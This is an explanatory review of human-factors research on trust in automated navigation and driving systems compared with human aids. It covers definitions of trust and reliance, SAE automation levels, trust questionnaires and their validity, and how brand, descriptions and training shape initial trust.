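# Initial trust in automated navigation and vehicle control, compared with trust in human aids

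## Automated aids, human aids and what trust means

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. In navigation and vehicle control, it concerns drivers, pilots, ship's officers and others who let a machine choose a route or steer, though they could often ask a person instead. People trust such help to some degree before they have seen it work. Those who trust a machine too much may rely on it for things it cannot do (misuse), and those who trust it too little may leave useful equipment switched off (disuse).

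For example, a woman is driving to a hospital appointment in a town she doesn't know. The navigation system shows a left turn at the next junction, but her passenger, who grew up nearby, tells her to go straight on. The driver is the operator, the person responsible for the task, and she has two aids, one automated and one human. She cannot check either of them before she reaches the junction. Whichever aid she follows, she is relying on it, and she will be late if it is wrong. She can also ignore both and follow the road signs.

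### Aids that inform, recommend or act

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), sort automation by four functions taken from earlier work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. For a driver the first two are much the same, since in both cases the aid informs her. A moving map that marks the car's position does this, and so does a passenger who reads out street names. A system that picks a route and displays the next turn recommends an action, as the passenger does when he tells her to go straight on. An autopilot or a lane-centring system acts, as does a co-pilot or relief driver who takes the controls. A single product can automate each function to a different degree, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of trust in people, automation and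 AI.

An aid's function determines how much an operator can learn about it without depending on it. A driver who has decided to ignore the moving map can still glance at it and see whether it puts the car on the right street. She learns less from a recommended route, because she sees the advice but, if she goes another way, never finds out how long the recommended route would have taken. She may learn nothing about a system that acts, such as lane centring, because it is off while she steers and she cannot see how it would have handled the bend.

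Lee and See's example is an automatic pump controller in a process plant, which operators cannot observe once they have switched to manual control. They suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a faulty system improves. Being unable to observe the system could also magnify small initial differences in trust. A slightly more trusting driver switches the system on, sees it work and comes to trust it more, while a less trusting driver drives manually and sees nothing that could change his mind.

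The usual terms for car systems that act come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association that sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drive |
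| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise constantly |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road, supervise constantly, step in when needed |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | Be ready to take over on request or after an evident failure |
| 4, high | Does all the driving under limited conditions, and handles its own failures | Nothing; the person is a passenger |
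| 5, full | Does the same wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Nothing; the person is a passenger |

The level of automation applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 1 on the way to the motorway and at Level 3 in a traffic jam. It also describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, states that at Levels 0 to 2 people are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". Reading a book is therefore misuse at Level 2 but proper at Level 4, though the two systems may feel alike from the driver's seat for long stretches. A navigation display has no level because it does not steer or brake.

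### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most researchers in the field have adopted Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or a person, so the definition covers both of the driver's aids. Under this definition, the question of trusting the navigation system would not arise if she knew the town by heart, because she would not depend on the system, or if she had no destination, because a wrong turn would not matter.

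Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that comes between beliefs and intentions, in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. For example, a driver going to a hospital believes that her navigation system uses live traffic data, because she has read about it, and that it found the motorway without trouble this morning. These beliefs lead her to trust that the system will get her to the hospital, an attitude that is as much feeling as judgement. Her trust helps form an intention to take the left turn the system recommends. If nothing prevents her, she acts on that intention and relies on the system by turning left.

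Workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the aid and the operator's confidence in her own ability also affect whether she intends to use it. A shortage of time or a mistake in setting up the system can then keep her from acting on that intention. The driver may therefore trust the navigation system completely and still not use it, because the junction is ten seconds away and she has not yet typed in the address, or because the trip is two streets long and typing the address would take more time than the system would save.

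Drivers also commonly rely on aids they do not trust. A driver who is lost after dark, with her passenger asleep and no idea which way to go, follows an arrow that she half suspects is wrong. Lee and See cite a navigation experiment by Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz that shows the effect of self-confidence. The system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who felt able to find their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

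Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, think Lee and See's account is missing perceived behavioural control, a person's belief that an action is within their control, which Ajzen included in the later version of his theory. For a car, Walker and colleagues take this to mean the driver's expectation that the system will drive and that she can regain control when she wants it. Including it explains a common case in which drivers rely on a system they trust little. A driver with doubts about lane centring may still switch it on, on an empty road in daylight, because she is sure she can take the wheel back.

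How much people trust automation appears to be only weakly related to how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

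In a US Army experiment, reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators worked through a set of simulated flight tasks. Automation was available for four of the tasks and was correct either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The kind of task and the workload predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their stated trust in this system did. This result fits the review, though an experiment with 17 people could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

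Lee and See report that, in older work on process control, an equation in which trust changes gradually after a fault accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance. That analysis followed operators over time, whereas the correlation in Patton and Wickens's review compares different people, so both findings can hold. A driver may use a system more as her own trust in it rises, even though drivers who trust it more than others do not reliably use it more. In comparisons between machines and people, a higher trust rating for one aid therefore does not establish that operators will follow it.

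Li and colleagues observe that research on trust between people more often defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, following a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, while research on automation defines it as an attitude. Willingness comes a step after attitude and is close to intention. Lee and See avoided defining trust as willingness because intentions also reflect workload and self-confidence, which have nothing to do with the aid's merits. A study that asked how willing people were to depend on a colleague, and then how they felt about a machine, would measure two different things.

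### Responding to an alarm and relying on silence

So far reliance has meant using an aid or following its advice, but research on warnings uses the word more narrowly. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance, which is acting because an alarm has gone off, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal because it has not. A driver with a blind-spot warning complies when she stays in her lane because the light is on, and relies on it when she pulls out without looking over her shoulder because the light is off. Drivers can respond to human aids in both ways too. If a driver has asked her passenger to call out when he sees the turning, she complies by turning when he calls and relies on him by driving on while he is silent.

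False alarms give people reason to stop complying with an aid's warnings, while missed hazards give them reason to stop relying on its silence. Chancey and Handley write in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) that earlier research suggests these errors work through separate processes, perhaps one sort of trust in signals and another in their absence. They propose that trust shapes behaviour only when the operator faces a noticeable choice and depending on the aid carries some risk. A driver has to choose how to respond to a sounding alarm, but she can easily overlook an unlit warning light and may depend on it without deciding to.

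Studies define terms such as "reliance" differently. Ranes and colleagues use "compliance" for an aviator switching automation on after a prompt, "delegation" for switching it on unprompted, and "reliance" for the share of time it stays on. According to *How Can I Trust You* (2025), a study of risk and automation failures, a driver who trusts a car's Level 3 automation will probably keep it on and monitor the driving less. Two experiments that both report "reliance" may therefore have measured different behaviours.

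### The grounds for trusting a person and a machine

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman hold that trust in a person is based on ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See pair these with performance, process and purpose, three bases of trust in automation from earlier work by Lee and Moray.

Ability in a person and performance in a machine are the closest match. The passenger knows the town, and the navigation system has found the right streets so far. Integrity means that a person keeps to principles one finds acceptable, as when the passenger admits he is unsure. Its counterpart is process, which covers how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. A route computed from last year's map may serve well on a motorway and badly in a town full of roadworks. Benevolence is the passenger's wish that the driver reach her appointment. Its counterpart is purpose, which covers why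 the designers built the system and whether the operator is using it for that. A navigation system made for cars may lead a lorry driver to a low bridge even though it works exactly as its makers intended.

People also use one basis for trust to make inferences about another. A driver may infer something about a system's method from watching it perform, or guess from its stated purpose how well it will perform. According to the research on people that Lee and See review, trust with several bases is fairly stable, while trust with only one can be fragile. A driver who trusts a system only because it has been right so far has little reason to keep trusting it when it is wrong.

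The match is weakest for benevolence, because a machine has no intentions of its own. Lee and See regard loyalty, goodwill and shared values as the most central elements of trust between people, and a navigation system can have none of them. It does reflect its designers' intentions, so a driver who suspects an app of favouring certain roads for commercial reasons is doubting the firm behind it. People still attribute motives to machines, particularly ones that talk. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which a male or female voice was enough to make people apply gender stereotypes to a computer.

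A machine also does not respond to being trusted. A passenger who knows that the driver is depending on him may take more care, and may take offence if she ignores him. She knows this, and it can affect what she does. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, found signs of this in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to someone they took for another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions, so its performance cannot explain any difference. Participants handed over more to the supposed colleague when they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy, but no such link appeared with the machine. Trust in the partner also predicted the handover less strongly when the partner seemed human. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but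 keep all of it when they use a machine.

Lee and See drew both contrasts in 2004, with fairly simple controllers in mind. Lee has since shifted the emphasis. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that research has concentrated on calibration, the match between trust and what a system can do, and has neglected the relationship that develops between people and more capable automation. A system that adapts to its user's habits does respond to how she treats it, though not because it cares what she thinks of it.

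## How trust is measured

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers ask people how much they trust an aid, watch what they do with it, or record bodily signs such as sweating. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty such measures in use. Questionnaires mostly measure trust itself and beliefs about the aid, while behaviour also depends on things such as perceived risk, so questionnaire and behavioural results can differ even when both measures are sound.

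### The Jian scale

The most popular questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. In Razin and Feigh's (2023) meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, about a fifth of the 173 experimental works sampled had used it. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier technical report on the same work, explains how they built the scale, starting from ordinary words. Earlier questionnaires had instead reflected their makers' theories of trust, and nobody had checked whether trust in a machine means the same as trust in a person.

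Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first wrote down what they understood by trust and distrust. They also judged which of 138 words, taken from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, were related to trust. This stage produced a list of 96 words. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, some with other people in mind, some with automated systems and some with neither. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 words most closely related to trust or distrust. A cluster analysis grouped the words that people judged similar, and the researchers turned the groups into statements.

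One questionnaire has twelve statements about a system, which respondents rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They include "I am wary of the system", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". Another, "The system behaves in an underhanded manner", was based on the words "sneaky" and "steal". Five of the statements are negative, so researchers who want a single trust score reverse those ratings before averaging.

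The word ratings suggested that trust means much the same thing for people and machines. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the top five words for both. The other two were "honesty" and "integrity" for people, and "honor" and "familiarity" for machines. Trust and distrust also seemed to be opposites, since words rated high for one were rated low for the other, with a correlation of about −0.95.

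Jian and colleagues state that, in the last step, they derived the items from the clusters for machines, but the word groups they list beside the items match their clusters for people. Razin and Feigh noticed this error and worked out what the machine clusters would have produced. The scale would have gained items on whether the system is loyal and whether it is trying to cheat the user, and "reliable" would have lost its separate item. The error may matter little, because the two sets of words fell in a very similar order (a rank correlation of 0.89). A more basic weakness is that only ten people supplied the similarity ratings for each kind of trust. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, add that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements rather than just the words.

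### Shorter ratings, scales from theory and scales for people

Muir's ratings are older and simpler. She drew on research into close relationships, which described trust as growing from predictability to dependability and then to faith. Operators rated a machine on these three qualities and on trust overall, but many later researchers kept only the overall rating. Lee and Moray adapted it, asking operators to rate their trust in an automatic pump controller and their confidence in running the pump by hand. They theorized that operators would use the controller when trust exceeded self-confidence. A single rating takes seconds and can be repeated throughout an experiment, but it is noisy and doesn't show why the operator trusts the machine. Razin and Feigh no longer recommend Muir's scale, which she and her colleagues developed in experiments with 6 to 12 people and which has seldom been tested.

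Other scales start from a theory of what trust consists of. Körber's 19-item questionnaire covers a system's competence, whether the user understands it, and what its developers intended. These roughly correspond to performance, process and purpose in Lee and See's account. Körber adapts Mayer's definition of trust, but the phrase "the attitude of a user to be willing to be vulnerable" combines attitude and willingness, which Lee and See kept separate. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database judged in *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) that the final items do not capture the construct as defined. An older scale by Madsen and Gregor had a similar problem. They proposed five components of trust, but when they analysed the answers, they found five groups of items that did not match those components.

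Questionnaires about trust between people are usually modelled on one that Mayer and Davis published in 1999. They designed it for organisations, with separate scores for ability, benevolence, integrity and trust, whereas the Jian scale combines such grounds for trust into one average score. Researchers have often adapted the Mayer and Davis items to automation, though the benevolence items don't suit a route planner well.

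### Evidence on validity

A questionnaire is internally consistent if people who agree with one item tend to agree with related ones, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The Jian scale does well on consistency. Studies generally report a Cronbach's alpha (the standard index of consistency, with a maximum of 1) above 0.85. Its validity is more doubtful, because answers can be consistent and still overstate trust.

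Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale is skewed toward positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that drivers trust a system in any absolute sense. The skew matters less when comparing two groups' ratings of two systems on the same scale, provided it affects both groups equally.

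Razin and Feigh criticise the content of the Jian scale's items. Researchers commonly use the scale to measure trust in a system's capability, but words such as "competence" and "predictability" dropped out during its construction, and most of what remains is about honesty, integrity and goodwill. A driver who believes that her lane-centring system is not deceptive but steers badly has few items on which to report the bad steering.

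Trust measurement is worse in the wider field. Razin and Feigh identified 62 questionnaires, of which 24 per cent had no evidence of consistency or validity and another 24 per cent had only Cronbach's alpha. A third of the experiments in their sample used a questionnaire the experimenters had made up. Results from such experiments are hard to compare because participants rating "trust" may have answered quite different questions.

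Razin and Feigh's meta-analysis pooled results from the better-tested questionnaires with several components. Overall trust had a partial correlation (a correlation that holds other factors constant) of 0.47 with belief in the aid's capability, 0.40 with the belief that it will follow accepted norms, and 0.37 with the belief that it shares the user's goals. The correlation with capability was only slightly stronger than the others, so a questionnaire about performance alone would miss much of what people mean by trust, even in a machine. These figures are provisional because results varied widely between studies and 15 of the 29 relationships in the analysis came from a single source.

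Overall trust had a partial correlation of 0.63 with the intention to use the aid, far stronger than the link between trust and actual dependence in Patton and Wickens's review. One likely reason is that people report both trust and intention on questionnaires, often minutes apart and in much the same frame of mind.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) has since tested the Jian scale more thoroughly. In the first study, 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for systems that performed well. A second study with 270 people varied the system's integrity, and trust scores differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. In both studies, trust scores were a better predictor of whether people intended to use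 the system than age, education or general tendency to trust.

This is good evidence that the scale separates trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones, but the scale could still be skewed, because it could score both too high. The participants also only read about the systems and reported their intentions, without having to let a car drive.

McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to its three strongest items, which concern confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. In two further studies with about 180 people each, the short version detected differences in performance and integrity much as the full one did. It is short enough to use repeatedly during a drive.

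Researchers also measured people's general tendency to trust other people and their tendency to trust machines. The tendency to trust machines usually went with higher scores for the system, but the tendency to trust people mostly did not. A questionnaire about faith in human nature is therefore a poor measure of dispositional trust in automation.

### What people do with an aid

Behavioural measures avoid some problems of questionnaires because they record what drivers do, such as leaving lane centring on for most of a journey, rather than what they report. Researchers often use the share of time for which automation is engaged. This share rises with trust, but also with workload, because a busy driver may leave the system on to free her attention. Lee and Moray proposed that operators prefer manual control but dislike the effort of switching back and forth, so a system may stay in whatever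 state it started in. If the experimenter has told participants to use the system whenever possible, a high share mainly shows that they followed the instruction.

When an aid gives advice, the simplest measure of trust is how often the operator's choice agrees with it. But a driver may agree because she trusts the advice or because she would have made the same choice anyway. To separate the two, some experimenters have participants choose first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Suppose a driver and a navigation system independently pick the same road at 80 of 100 junctions, and she switches to the system's choice at five of the other 20. Her final choices agree with the advice 85 per cent of the time, but she switched in only a quarter of the cases where they differed.

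The second figure is closer to a measure of trust, but it also depends on how sure the driver was of her first choice, since someone who guessed will switch readily. The effort of reconsidering and the perceived risk affect it too. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on themselves when the stakes are high. The procedure also changes the task, because drivers do not normally commit to a road before looking at the arrow.

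Takeover time is the time a driver needs to respond when automation fails or hands back control. Researchers often read a slow response as a sign of high trust because they assume the driver had stopped paying attention, but the driver may just as well have been tired, holding a phone or facing a difficult scene. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence for this link as mixed. In advice tasks, by contrast, researchers usually take quick acceptance of advice as a sign of trust and slow acceptance as a sign of doubt. Response times therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what the person was doing.

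Gaze has a better record as a measure of trust. In an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues, discussed by Walker and colleagues, drivers of automated cars who reported more trust looked less often at what the car was doing. An eye tracker can record this without interrupting the drive. However, the developers of a questionnaire for air-traffic controllers found that monitoring is not simply the opposite of trust, according to Razin and Feigh. Drivers using a Level 2 system are supposed to watch the road all the time, so a driver who does may be following instructions rather than doubting the system. Boredom can also make people check more, and a heavy workload can leave them no time to check.

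Because each behaviour has several causes, Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to pair behavioural measures with a questionnaire. Researchers can also ask people what they intend to do, as Lyons and Stokes did in an experiment on routes for military convoys. The task must involve some real or simulated loss, or participants may follow a navigation arrow without trusting it.

Physiological measures could track trust continuously without relying on what people are willing to report. Skin conductance rises with sweating, and heart rate changes with stress, so a driver who trusts her car should in theory stay calmer while it drives. But both also respond to excitement, workload and difficult traffic, and Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as a main measure of trust. Brain recordings can show surprise when automation makes an error, and brain scans have shown differences between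 trust in people and trust in machines. These methods need specialised equipment and are still mostly useful for studying how trust arises, rather than for measuring how much trust a driver has.

### When to measure

The timing of a trust question affects what it measures. In an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues describe, 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove a set route ten times over two months. Their trust on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A researcher who asked only after the tenth drive would have measured the drivers' settled trust but not their initial trust.

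Asking after every trial shows how trust changes between those points. But even the first answer comes too late to measure initial trust, because the driver has already seen the system work once. Similarly, a participant's first choice between her own route and the system's can reflect initial trust, but once she has seen the outcome, her choices also reflect experience.

Asking about trust at the end is least disruptive, but participants then have to remember how they felt earlier. Asking repeatedly can increase their workload, as in a study cited by Kohn and colleagues where repeated use of a six-item workload questionnaire raised it by 18 per cent. The 12-item Jian scale, the field's most popular questionnaire, usually measures learned trust because researchers usually give it at the end of a block of trials or of the whole task.

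To measure initial trust, researchers must ask people before they first use the aid. Walker and colleagues recommend naming the type of system and the situation, since a person might trust an automated car on a motorway but not in a town centre. It also matters whether participants have already read an explanation or seen the car. A general question about machines is unsuitable because it measures dispositional trust rather than trust in the particular aid. Items about familiarity also fit badly at this stage, because participants may have only just heard of the system, and Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception can itself arouse suspicion.

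### A fair comparison between a person and a machine

Comparing trust in machines with trust in people requires scores that mean the same for both. Using a different questionnaire for each can reverse the result. Suppose a driver thinks her navigation system is mediocre and gives it 4 on the seven positive items of the Jian scale. It has never occurred to her that the system might deceive or harm her, so she answers 1 to the five negative items, which become 7 when reversed. Her average is 5.25. She thinks better of her passenger and gives him 5 on every item of a scale designed for people. The navigation system gets the higher trust score, although she would rather follow the passenger's directions.

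If she had rated both on whether she was confident in them, found them reliable and could trust them, the passenger would have scored higher, 5 to 4. The same items can be used for people and machines because trust questionnaires for the two measure similar things. Razin and Feigh compared their results with a review of scales for trust between people and found that most of the components matched.

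Even when the same words are used to rate people and machines, they may not mean the same thing. When Jian and colleagues had people rate words in relation to other people, the ratings for distrust were milder than those for trust, which did not happen with machines. They suggest that people may find it unpleasant to think about relationships in terms of distrust. A driver might therefore hesitate to call her passenger deceptive but not hesitate to say the same of a device. "Integrity" is a moral quality in a passenger but may mean little more than sound construction in a navigation system.

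Malle and Ullman's questionnaire lets respondents skip items that do not apply, so they don't have to judge the benevolence of a route planner. However, the averages for the automated and human aids may then come from different items, in which case the comparison should use only items that respondents answered for both. Changing "the system" to "my passenger" also needs checking, because altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have treated the Jian scale.

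The aids must also match. Their advice should have the same content, timing and form. If the person speaks while the machine shows text, a difference in trust may come from the voice. Both aids must be right and wrong on the same occasions or, if the researcher measures trust before use, come with the same description of their past record. Only the label should differ, so that half the participants believe the advice comes from a person and half believe it comes from a machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues did this in their pasteurisation plant by using the same controller as both the human and the machine aid.

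Participants must believe the label that tells them whether an aid is human or automated, which researchers can check by asking them afterwards. The human and automated labels should also imply the same level of skill. Comparing "a navigation system" with "a passenger" compares a specialised product with someone who may never have seen the town, so any difference in trust could reflect expertise rather than whether the aid is human.

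A comparison this strict isolates the effect of believing that an aid is human or automated. But it also removes much of what distinguishes a real passenger from an automated aid, such as his ability to explain why he prefers one road or to admit that he is no longer sure. A driver might trust aids with either label equally in the laboratory and still trust her actual passenger more, because she can ask him questions.

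## Trust before first use

A driver collects a hire car with a lane-centring system. She has never used one, but she already trusts it to some degree before she leaves the car park. Since she has not seen it steer, this initial trust must come from other sources, such as her attitude to machines, the car's brand or the leaflet in the glovebox.

### The layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which differs with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, so the same driver may trust lane centring more on a quiet road than in heavy traffic, or more in some moods than in others. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system.

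Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust further into two parts. The first rests on what a person knows before using the system, including its reputation and their experience of similar products. The second changes as the person watches the system perform. In this scheme, the driver's initial trust combines her disposition, her situation in the car park and what she already knows.

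Research on driving often treats the layers of trust as stages. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023), dispositional trust exists before a driver has heard of a system, initial trust forms once she knows about it but has not used it, and further trust develops during and after the drive. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, use "situational trust" for trust that changes during a drive, and infer it from gaze, pupil size and braking. Hoff and Bashir's situational trust can exist before the drive begins, so two studies of "situational trust" may concern different things.

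Initial trust can outlast the first use. Cui and colleagues describe a study by Merritt and Ilgen in which people who trusted an automated weapons detector more on first impression also trusted it more after using it, and were more inclined to use it.

### Disposition and category

Some people trust more readily than others, and the difference is fairly stable. According to Lee and See, people's scores on Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a 1967 questionnaire about trust in other people, correlate at 0.56 with their scores seven months later. Disposition matters most when people know little about the person or system they are dealing with, so it should affect a driver's trust more before the first drive than after a week with the car.

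Lee and See cite evidence that trusting people are better than others at predicting who will prove trustworthy, so a trusting disposition is not the same as gullibility. An experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had a similar result with automation. When a system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

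Long experience also shapes a person's general attitude to automation. Riley found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. A driver who has used cruise control for twenty years may likewise start out trusting the hire car more than someone who has always driven old cars would, even if neither has used lane centring before.

A driver who knows nothing about a particular system can still put it in a category, as people do with each other. In Lee and See's example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. A driver who hears that her car has "an autopilot" may assume it can do whatever she believes aircraft autopilots can do. Even a narrow label can raise people's opinion of a machine. In work by Nass and Moon, people thought a television set showing only news provided better content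 than one showing all kinds of programmes.

Judging an aid by its category takes little effort, but the resulting trust can be fragile. It fails if the person chooses the wrong category, as when a driver mistakes a lane-centring system for one that can also avoid a parked lorry. It can also collapse when something abnormal happens, because the category is a guide only to normal operation. The broadest belief of this kind is the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines in general work without error.

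### Reputation and brand

Even false hearsay can change how people respond to a system. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after a system has given false alarms. Lee and See report that Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found hearsay could counteract this effect if it suggested that false alarms were rarer than they were.

The most familiar source of a new car's reputation is its brand. Cui and colleagues surveyed 206 Japanese drivers, half of them women, about nine car brands. They asked the drivers to imagine each brand selling cars with Level 5 automation, which can drive anywhere a skilled person could. The drivers rated their trust in the brand and then in its imaginary system, both from 1 to 7. Nobody could have used such a system, so the second rating measured initial trust in a strict sense.

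Trust in a brand and trust in its system correlated at 0.65. The correlation was similar for men (0.70) and women (0.60) and did not depend on age. The most trusted brand, a Japanese one, scored 4.75 and its system 3.91. The least trusted, an American one, scored 3.15 and its system 3.08. The systems' scores were closer together than the brands', and even the most trusted brand's system scored slightly below the midpoint of 4. Trust in the brand seems to have reduced drivers' doubts about full automation without removing them.

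The correlation probably overstates the influence of the brand. Each driver rated a brand and its system one after the other, so generous raters would tend to rate both highly. Cui and colleagues mention a study by Forster and colleagues in which brand reputation had no effect on trust in automated driving, while information about the system's reliability did. Drivers may rely on the brand when they have no other information, as in the survey, and give it less weight once they have read how well the system works.

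In a follow-up survey, 103 drivers listed words they associated with five of the brands. One brand evoked about as many words as the two most trusted brands, but nearly a quarter of its words concerned recent unethical conduct, and its trust scores were middling. A scandal unrelated to automation may reduce initial trust in a firm's automated car, though one brand is weak evidence for this.

### Descriptions and training

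Manufacturers can also shape initial trust directly. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) lists tutorials, user guides, marketing and training among the information drivers receive before use.

Jieun Lee tested how a written description affected trust among 56 drivers aged 19 to 75, none of whom had tried automated driving. The drivers would use a simulated car with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Beforehand, they all read what the system could do and were told that it would sometimes hand back control. Half also read about possible reasons for this, such as heavy fog or a broken sensor, and saw the warning that would appear. The drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 after reading, after a practice drive and after each of four further drives.

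The fuller description had no detectable effect on how much drivers trusted the car. Before driving, half of each group said they trusted it. Trust ratings rose after a practice drive of five to ten minutes and again after the next drive. By the end, 24 of the 28 drivers with the fuller description and 22 of the 28 with the shorter one said they trusted the car.

Other studies that Jieun Lee cites did find effects of prior information, but in different directions. Hergeth and colleagues found lower early trust among drivers who had read about a system's limitations, and Beggiato and Krems found the same when an introduction mentioned potentially critical situations. Körber and colleagues gave some drivers an introduction designed to promote trust, and these drivers relied on the automation more and were less attentive. Victor and colleagues reported that a detailed description led to too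 much trust. What a text emphasises therefore probably matters more than how much information it gives. A leaflet that lists the roads on which lane centring fails should leave the driver of the hire car more cautious than a leaflet of the same length that praises the car's sensors.

Training offers more than a leaflet because people can practise. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) assigned 84 people with little or no knowledge of automated cars to four groups of 21. One group had no training. The other three spent about an hour on the same material, which covered the system's abilities and limits and when control passes between car and driver. One of these groups watched it on a screen, and the other two practised in a virtual-reality headset, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

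Everyone then drove a simulated Level 3 car, which does all the driving under limited conditions but can signal the driver to take over. They watched a nature documentary while the automation was on. Each of the three drives included an urgent request to take over because a car was blocking the lane. At the first request, people without training took 4.6 seconds to respond on average, compared with 3.7 seconds after video training and 2.8 to 2.9 seconds after virtual reality training. The groups no longer differed at the second and third requests.

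Trust followed a similar course. After the first drive, it averaged 3.7 on a 12-item questionnaire in the untrained group and 4.1 in the video group, and both virtual-reality groups trusted the car significantly more than the untrained group. By the end of the third drive, trust had risen to 5.2 in the untrained group and 5.4 in the video group, and no groups differed significantly, so the early advantage from an hour of training had disappeared after two more drives.

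Ebnali and colleagues asked about trust only at the end of the first drive, so their experiment does not show how training affected initial trust. The trained drivers may have started with more trust, or all four groups may have started with the same trust and the untrained drivers may have lost some after an unexpected request to take over. A trust rating between the training and the first drive would have distinguished these explanations.

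### Whether faith comes first or last

Researchers have also disagreed about the order in which the grounds for trust develop. In 1985, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in close relationships develops in three stages. At first, a woman trusts her partner because his behaviour is predictable. As she learns more about him, she comes to see him as a dependable person, and her trust no longer concerns particular acts. Eventually she has faith that he will support her in situations neither of them has faced before, where his past behaviour may not predict what he will do.

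Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. An operator would first notice that a machine acts consistently, then come to count on the machine as a whole, and only later have faith that it will work in new conditions.

Muir and Moray (1996) tested this in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. According to Jieun Lee, six male engineering students tried to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible, and could set a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Overheated milk burned and was wasted, and underheated milk had to be recirculated. After training, the students worked with pumps that responded accurately, with a constant error or with a variable error. The display of the pump's rate could also be accurate or have either type of error, which made nine combinations.

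The students repeatedly rated the pump on predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. Muir and Moray then used regression to find which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust at different times. Faith was the best predictor early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir had expected the reverse order.

Muir and Moray report that, with a few exceptions, operators' level of trust changed little with experience, and much less than the basis for that trust. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it.

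Lee and See attribute the reversed order to the information operators had. Predictability, dependability and faith correspond to performance, process and purpose, their three grounds for trusting a machine. New operators had not seen the pump perform, but they had read a description of what it was for, so they could trust its purpose immediately and learn about its performance later. Couples in Rempel's theory start with predictability because they can watch each other's behaviour from the first meeting but need time to learn each other's motives.

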